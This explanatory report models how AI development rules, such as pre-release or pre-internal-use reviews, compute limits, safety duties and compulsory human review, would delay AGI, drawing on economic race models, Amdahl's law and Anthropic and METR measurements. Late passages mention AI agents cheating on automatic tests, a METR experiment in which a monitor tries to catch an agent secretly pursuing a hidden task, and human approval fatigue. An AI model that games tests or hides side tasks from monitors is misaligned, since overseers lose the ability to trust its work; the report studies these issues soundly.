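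### Three rules compared

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe any actual law. The 60 days are an assumption too, not a measured review time.

**(a) A review before public release.** A law could require a 60-day review before customers can use a new model but let the laboratory use it internally from the first day. Researchers could start building the next model immediately, so the review would slow research only if the laboratory lost enough revenue to affect it. The laboratory could keep selling its previous model during the review, so it would lose only the extra income from the new one. Even if this loss cut its compute by 10% throughout Gan's 18 months, the formula gives a delay of only about 18 days.

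**(b) A review before internal use.** The law now forbids the laboratory's own researchers to use the model until the 60-day review ends. Suppose AGI is four generations away, each generation depends on the one before it, and the researchers can do nothing useful while they wait. The four reviews then add 240 days, or about eight months.

That is the most that four such reviews could add, because researchers usually have other work to do. Let $R$ be the length of the review and $W$ the number of days of necessary work that they can do without the new model, such as preparing data or setting up chips. Over four generations, the delay is

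$$4 \times \max(0,\; R - W).$$

If researchers have 45 days of such work in each generation, every review delays the research by 15 days and the total delay falls from 240 days to 60. If they have 60 days of it, the reviews cause no delay. Work counts towards $W$ only if the laboratory would otherwise have had to do it later, so tidying up old code to pass the time doesn't count.

Researchers can also keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as good. This helps explain why Lifland's group expected a moderate waiting rule to cause a delay of only about two months.

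Growing compute reduces the delay further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the delay caused by a complete stop in research. Under that formula, one 60-day stop at the start of the 18 months delays completion by about 22 days, because the laboratory resumes with more compute than it had before. Four such stops, spaced evenly through the research, would delay completion by about 140 days even if nobody did useful work during them.

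**(c) Compute for compliance.** A third law has no waiting period but requires tests and reports that take half a percentage point of the laboratory's compute away from research. At 0.11 months per point, this delays arrival by 0.055 months, or about two days over the whole period. Compliance would have to take about eight percentage points to delay arrival by a month.

A long list of required tests can therefore matter much less than one sentence on who may use the model during testing. But the two days cover only compute. If the tests also occupied the few people who can manage the next training run, law (c) would become a waiting rule in practice, and the delay would depend on how long the tests took them.

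### One-off delays and a lower rate of progress

A rule can delay research once, as a single review does, or slow it permanently. If research otherwise advances steadily, a single 60-day delay postpones AGI by 60 days whether it is two years away or ten. Slowing research by 5% postpones AGI by 38 days if it is two years away and by more than six months if it is ten. A review that delays every generation of AI systems has an effect similar to slower research, because the total delay grows with the number of generations still to come.

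The contrast is sharper when compute is growing. The table shows how much three restrictions would delay the end of Gan's period if it were otherwise due after 18 months or after 36. Gan gives the first two delays in the 18-month column, and the others follow from the same equations.

| Restriction | Delay if due after 18 months | Delay if due after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| All research stops for the first 12 months | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
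| Research share permanently halved | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| Growth rate of compute permanently halved | 4.5 months | 16.1 months |

After a complete stop, the laboratory gradually catches up, so the further away AGI is, the less the stop delays it. The next advance still comes 12 months late, so a rule can delay the next model by a year and AGI by much less. Halving the research share causes a delay that approaches six months but never exceeds it, because the laboratory is always six months behind in research compute. Only slower growth in compute causes a delay that keeps getting longer.

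Input rules could therefore be the most powerful of the four kinds over a long period. For the same reason, lost revenue could matter more than a review if it permanently reduced how fast a laboratory could add chips. The reviews in law (a) seem unlikely to cause such a reduction, but a rule that closed off a large market might.

But compute may not keep doubling every six months. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled at that rate between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which Gan calls "a fast case", and three years of such growth would mean 64 times as much compute. If growth slowed for other reasons, such as a shortage of electricity, laboratories would find it harder to catch up after a pause. If there were no growth, a 12-month pause would delay completion by the full 12 months.

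## Economic models of competing laboratories

If a rule reduces the compute a laboratory has for research, the laboratory can make up the loss by serving fewer customers. How much the rule delays research therefore depends on the laboratory's priorities as well as the rule's requirements, and those priorities depend partly on the laboratory's rivals. Economists study such situations by writing down what each laboratory gains and loses, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no laboratory could do better by changing only its own.

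These models can show which rules change a laboratory's incentives to hurry. They can't predict when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has measured their inputs, such as how much a company would earn by reaching AGI first.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The teams' "enmity" $e$ measures how much they mind losing, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad to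 them as a disaster).

Suppose there are $n$ teams and none knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance when

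$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. Information makes things worse. If the two teams know their own abilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

This is an argument for early rules that hold every team to the same high safety standard. Under such rules, the most capable team still wins, and its AI is safer. A law that made teams publish their capabilities might backfire. The model covers how skimping on safety changes which team wins, but not when that team wins, so it can't show whether a safety standard would delay AGI.

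### Adopting a technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) does include time, but it studies how fast the economy should adopt a new technology, not how fast laboratories should develop it. In the model, the technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to go back. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the sector cannot go back, and the damage.

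As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is, it has a 10% chance of striking each year. After ten years without a disaster, they would put the chance that one is coming at about 26%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come.

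In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government can't set them, it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

This supports early rules on use, but in the model the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so the model assumes that such rules don't slow research. That assumption is reasonable unless a ban closes off enough of the market to reduce laboratories' investment in chips.

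The model also assumes that people learn about the dangers equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024) studies the same choice of how fast to adopt AI and reports that his model generally favours faster adoption, because people learn about harms by using the technology.

### What a month is worth to a racing laboratory

The most detailed model of how rules affect the pace of research is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where Gan also derived the formula for arrival dates used above. It covers the same period, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts. Each of $N$ laboratories chooses a constant share $x$ of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Laboratory $n$ tries to maximise

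$$U_n = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} H(x_m)\Bigr)\; e^{-rT(x_n)}\;(\Pi p_n + B).$$

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs during the period. $H(x)$ is the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk summed over the whole period, if every laboratory uses the share $x$. Each laboratory contributes one $N$th of this hazard, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

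The second factor makes later success worth less. $T(x_n)$ is the laboratory's arrival date and $r$ is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. The last factor is commercial. Every surviving laboratory is worth $B$, and one also wins a prize $\Pi$, with probability

$$p_n = \Bigl(\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\kappa\,[T(x_n)-T(x_m)]}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much a head start matters. In Gan's example it is 0.075 a month, so a laboratory that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

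The value of a month, $V$, is the fall in cumulative hazard if every laboratory takes a month longer. Waiting can reduce the hazard because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan finds in three steps how large $V$ must be before a racing laboratory will accept the delay.

1. If one laboratory slows down alone, it removes only its own part of the hazard, $V/N$.
2. It gives up $r$ through discounting and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ through worse odds of winning. Here $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. With three laboratories, these losses are 0.25% and 2.5%.
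3. It accepts the month only if $V/N$ is at least as large as those losses together. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With three laboratories, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month, which Gan calls the racing hurdle. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, and the danger that each laboratory imposes on the other two and ignores contributes 0.50. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. If the three laboratories chose a pace together, someone would win the prize whatever pace they chose, and each laboratory would take all of the danger into account. They would then accept any month of delay that reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the racing hurdle.

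A rule can therefore slow this race either by limiting research directly or by changing one of the terms in the hurdle. For example, making each laboratory count all the danger its own research creates would lower the hurdle to 2.75%. Research would fall to 3.1% of compute, and the period would last about 37 months by the arrival-date formula. Ordinary liability law probably couldn't achieve this, since a catastrophe would leave no company to sue. A government would have to charge for the risk in advance.

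### A rule for everyone and restraint by one

Three racing laboratories each put 50% of their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint value, they each put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the best share of compute is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

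The figure of 69 months depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years, which would give each laboratory nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with. It also reflects only the laboratories' joint interests, since Gan's calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The robust result is that laboratories acting together would choose to go much more slowly than they do when racing.

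Restraint by a single laboratory achieves far less. The research shares and probabilities in the table come from Gan, and the arrival times are calculated with the arrival-date formula.

| Restrained share | Rivals' share in response | First arrival if one laboratory is restrained | Arrival if all are restrained | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained |
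|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 69 months | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 33.1 months | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 28.2 months | 68% | 52% |

When one of the three laboratories almost abandons capability research, the other two slow down somewhat, but the first of them to reach artificial general intelligence does so only two months late. Risk falls by 27% of the amount it would fall if the same limit applied to all three. A law that covered only one of three leading laboratories would have the same weakness as a voluntary pledge.

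Other economists are more hopeful about how rivals would respond. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three teach. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the prize, $\Pi$, and the number of laboratories, $N$. Rivals slow down if $\Pi/B$ is greater than $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's example has three laboratories and a prize of $3B$, which is on the boundary, so even the direction of the response is uncertain.

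### The number of laboratories

In Gan's model, more competitors generally mean a faster race. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two laboratories put 11% of their compute into research and take 27.7 months, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and take 14.6 months.

A costly rule that drove out smaller laboratories could therefore slow the ones that remained. Gan holds each laboratory's compute fixed, but the survivors might buy the chips of those that left. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for this by holding the industry's total resources fixed, and they also find that splitting those resources among more firms shifts more of them towards speed.

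The result still does not hold in every case. If Gan instead assumes that each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, more competitors do not necessarily lead each one to do more research. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues' model also has cases where extra teams reduce the risk. A regulator would be unwise to weaken competition based on these models alone.

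Sharing research is another way to reduce the pressure. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance all of them together. Each would therefore take account of all the danger it added, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would have reasons to delay publication or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The result shows what secrecy adds to the race, but it is not a good prediction of what an open-source law would do.

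### Safety duties that leave speed free

Many rules on present models require safety work without limiting research. Gan models such a rule by making every laboratory spend a fixed share of its compute on safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. But the laboratories also increase their research from 50% of compute to 75%, because safer models make each month of waiting less valuable while the reward for arriving early stays the same. As a result, the period ends after about 16 months instead of 18.

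In this model, a strict safety duty makes AI safer and AGI arrive sooner. Critics who say such a duty must delay AGI and supporters who expect that delay would both be wrong. The duty would still protect people through the safety work itself.

The acceleration is probably exaggerated. With 25% of compute going to safety and 75% to research, customers get nothing at all. Gan's laboratories can do this because income from customers doesn't enter their payoff, but real laboratories have bills to pay. The outcome depends on where the safety compute comes from:

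- If all 20 extra points come from customers and research stays at 50%, the period still takes 18 months.
- If they all come from research, the formula gives 21 months, a delay of three.
- If laboratories can choose freely and don't need the revenue, they finish about two months early.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms have no customers to take resources from, so more safety necessarily means slower progress. Between these extremes, Gan calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that moving compute from customer services to safety research, and using more of it early, could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

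Audits that do not limit research speed also fail to slow the race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement, and concludes that the accord leaves every term in the racing hurdle unchanged. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and laboratories kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because laboratories would speed up in response, it would fall only to 66%. Over a range of such improvements, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

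This conclusion applies only to audits that run alongside research. The economic model has no stage at which a laboratory must wait for an auditor before using a new AI model, so it can't show the effect of that wait.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, so a rule that reduced those resources, such as a limit on compute, would delay it. But when there are few firms, extra resources can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. The limit could then make AGI more dangerous as well as later.

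### Limits on risk

A government could directly cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that the delay caused by such a cap is unpredictable because it depends on how productive safety research is. A cap that causes a 12-month delay under Gan's main assumption causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. By contrast, a rule that fixes how laboratories divide their compute causes the same delay however well safety research works, but the level of risk varies.

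A delay can also be harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In that case, limiting research to 7.7% of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The one exception Gan finds is a 12-month pause at the start, which would lower the probability by 4.7 points even without safety learning, because laboratories would resume with more compute and spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. This result assumes that advancing faster doesn't itself make each step more dangerous.

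### How much of the result Gan assumed

The race model assumes the 50% research share, and Gan chose $\kappa$ to reproduce it. The contest's 7.5 points are what is left of the hurdle that a 50% share requires after subtracting discounting and the ignored danger. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that the prize drives laboratories to race.

The risk figures are assumptions too. The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the probability is 25%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, which is still almost seven times the hurdle under a common rule. At 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. Removing it second closes 20%, compared with 39%. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of $\kappa$ makes laboratories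 choose the 50% share. This is a serious limitation because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5% to 10%.

The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, which is plausible because the median forecasts that Gan quotes from the AI Futures Project run from 9 to 18 months. In a 9-month period, the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either by almost stopping or by racing as fast as possible. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, laboratories put 95% of their compute into research when the period is 9 or 12 months long. Laboratories still race faster than a common rule would allow, but the particular numbers change.

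### When laboratories can watch each other

Gan's laboratories each choose a constant research share, but real ones can change their pace when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

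Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard" $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$, the constant risk that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing risk does:

- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}} < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by racing.
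- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}} > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

For example, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at $g = 0.9$, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger. Better safety work makes a race less likely here, the opposite of its effect in Gan's model. This is because firms that pace themselves can advance as fast as safety does, so faster safety progress reduces what they give up by not racing.

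In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, in which the firm that is behind races while the leader may hold back. But participants in a simple game have much less at stake than companies do.

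If firms can respond to each other, their choices depend on what they know about each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys a model after a delay $L$ and that its progress stays hidden until then. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival notices. When the risk is moderate, restraint is therefore possible only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could help by revealing progress sooner.

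In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information increases the danger, but teams choose once and can't react to what they later learn. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic for companies that adjust their plans every few months. An audit that let rivals see each other's internal progress might therefore slow the race without a limit on the pace of development, but only if the firms thought the danger was large enough. Even then, both firms might still race.

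A review before public release could have the opposite effect. If it held models back for 60 days while research continued in secret, it would lengthen $L$ and make restraint harder to sustain. Publishing a model's capabilities at the start of the review would avoid much of this problem.

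## Human review inside the laboratories

Unlike the laboratories in these economic models, which need only compute, real laboratories also need people. As AI does more of the research, people spend more of their time checking its work. They read AI-written code before adding it to the company's software, decide whether to trust an experiment's result, and choose which training runs go ahead. Laboratories do much of this anyway, because they want their models to work. A development rule could make this review compulsory, and how much that slowed progress would depend on how fast the rest of the research was moving.

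### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of those days reviewing the work. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 9, but review still takes 10. The project now takes 19 days, and review has gone from a tenth of the time to more than half.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If review takes a share $r$ of the original time and everything else becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

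$$S = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/k}.$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, $S$ is about 5.3. Even if AI did everything else instantly, $S$ could not exceed $1/r = 10$.

| Speed of the other work | Days without review | Days with review | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 times faster | 45 | 55 | 18% |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 19 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10.9 | 92% |

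Without AI, ten days of checking make the project 11% longer. When AI does the other work ten times faster, the same ten days more than double its length. An unchanged review rule could therefore seem to slow projects only slightly when lawmakers pass it, but slow them greatly later.

The calculation assumes that everything else stops during the review. If people check one project while AI works on the next, the laboratory can finish a project every 10 days instead of every 19. With a second team of reviewers, it could finish one every 9 days. As with a review before internal use, this works only if the next project doesn't depend on the results of the last.

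The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't increase the amount of work to check, though it probably does. If each line took as long to read as before, the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic would require eight times as much reviewing. Anthropic has written that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". Its staff also have far more ideas and new tools than time to pursue them, so removing the review wouldn't remove every limit on their speed.

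### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also explained its methods so that other laboratories could measure the same things.

**AI's share of the research.** Anthropic says that AI leads research, rather than collaborating with people on it, when the AI makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. A person can still review a project that Claude led, so the figure is not the share of work that went unchecked. It also depends on how research is divided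 into tasks and how those tasks are weighted. Ho, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the US government's database of what each occupation involves.

The measurement of agent oversight shows how well people can monitor what AI agents do on Anthropic's systems, and intervene. Agents can hand out dozens of tasks to other agents, so someone who reads only the final result may miss most of what happened. This is the most important of the three measurements for a law on human review, because a review that can't detect problems takes time without protecting anyone.

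Anthropic tracks how much of its compute goes to each purpose, and calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But compute figures would be weak evidence of how much human review slows research. While staff check one result, the laboratory can run other experiments on its chips, so its compute use might look the same whether or not review was delaying the research.

These are Anthropic's figures about itself. The company expects them to change if laboratories agree to slow down, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes other public evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". To find $r$ in Amdahl's law, a laboratory would also have to record how long its people spend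 checking AI's work and how long that work waits for review.

### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside look at how fast a laboratory is progressing while people are still involved in the work. It lasted 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

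METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included. All these figures are above 1, so the acceleration is much more certain than its size.

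The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's complaint about code review, but both could be right. Review might slow the research and still let it go twice as fast as before, or Anthropic might have relieved the bottleneck by automating some of the checking. Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. It also redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

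A law could require human review only once AI had sped up research by a certain amount, but this would work only if someone noticed the speedup in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

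### From faster researchers to faster progress

Amdahl's law gives the effect of review on a project. Review has a smaller effect on progress towards AGI, because that progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, when interpreting METR's estimate. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

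If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra concludes that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

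Combining Cotra's assumptions with the 100-day project gives a rough idea of what human review could cost. Let $G$ be the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI helped, and suppose that half of the earlier progress came from better algorithms. Then

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{S}.$$

If AI does everything ten times faster, including the checking, $S$ is 10 and $G$ is about 2.1. If people must still do the checking, $S$ falls to 5.3 and $G$ to about 1.65, so human review nearly halves the researchers' speed but slows progress by only about a fifth. If AGI would otherwise be two years away, human review would delay it by about six months.

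The slowdown grows quickly as AI improves. If AI could do everything a hundred times faster, the same review would slow progress by 63%. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the ten days of checking are invented. The example shows how review could seriously slow progress, but it doesn't predict how long review would delay AGI.

It is also unclear how much faster researchers now work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings, four times faster. According to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelve times by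 November.

Such reports are weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that it had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI.

### Experiments on checking AI's work

That research includes a 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

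Checking the AI's output accounted for only part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, about 11 of the 119 minutes would be spent checking. Even if checking took no time, the task would still take about 108 minutes with AI.

The models of early 2025 are long out of date, and METR's next trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, had a different result. The original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026, METR warned that these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to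 do without AI. It decided to redesign the experiment because AI had become so useful that researchers were struggling to find people willing to work without it.

Anthropic has compared Claude's judgement with its researchers' more directly. It picked 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, then asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged the answers. This judge preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so people's judgement was still valuable in those cases. An AI judge may, however, favour answers that resemble its own.

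None of these experiments tested a regulation. METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it, and the programmers could check its output as carefully as they liked. To measure the effects of compulsory review, researchers would need to give everyone the same AI, require a randomly chosen half to check its output in a set way, and compare how long each group took and how many errors got through.

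### Will review slow research or become a formality?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A law requiring them to keep doing so would hardly slow OpenAI now, but it would cause a delay once the company would otherwise have handed those decisions to AI.

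Reviewers would still find errors. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, so roughly a quarter of its attempts failed or needed correcting. If regulation required a person to understand every important piece of work, and AI kept getting faster, Amdahl's law suggests that review could eventually become the main limit on the speed of research.

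But people may not check carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, and users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well be harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Employees facing hundreds of compulsory approvals a day might do the same. The law would then delay research by a few seconds per approval and protect people very little.

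Anthropic responded to this fatigue by letting an AI classifier make many of the decisions. Claude also now reviews every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic calculated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is impressive, because the company's engineers had missed all of them. But the calculation didn't measure how many bugs people would catch that Claude would miss, so it doesn't establish that human reviewers are unnecessary.

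If a law allowed AI to do the checking, review would speed up along with everything else and would largely stop being a bottleneck. The protection would then depend on how good the AI reviewer was. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model watched an agent at work and tried to detect whether it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. This is a particular problem for frontier research, because a laboratory may have no model strong enough to watch its newest one, except another copy of it.

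Some work needs little human checking because a computer can check the results. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A law that exempted such work from human review would slow research much less than one that required review of all work, although agents sometimes cheat on automatic tests, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

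Lawmakers could also reserve human review for the biggest decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or give a new model access to the company's systems. Suppose this review took one day of the original 100 instead of ten. If AI did the rest ten times faster, the project would take 10.9 days, and review would take up 9% of that time. If AI did it a hundred times faster, the project would take about two days, and review would take up half. Narrower review therefore delays the bottleneck until AI is much faster. Human checks on major decisions might also matter most at that point.

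A strict review law could therefore slow research more and more as AI improved, even if it had almost no effect at first. Laboratories would have a growing incentive to approve work without reading it, and inspectors would find it hard to tell a careful approval from a careless one. Unless the law required reviewers to show that they understood what they had approved, review would be more likely to become a formality than to keep slowing research.

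## Regulation and innovation in other industries

No government has yet required an AI laboratory's staff to check everything their models produce, so nobody can measure what such a law would do. Other industries have been regulated for decades, and economists have looked there for natural experiments, in which a rule applies to one group but not to a similar one. The second group shows roughly what would have happened without the rule.

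### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen) uses records of 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 to study how these duties affect patenting. The share of firms with a patent rises almost linearly with the number of employees, drops just below 50, and then rises more slowly.

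Firms of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their goods rose. Manufacturers generally patented more, and larger ones responded more strongly. But firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than this pattern would predict, as if they were avoiding growth.

Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that, across the whole country, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip below 50 employees is visible in the data, but the 5.7% depends on the model.

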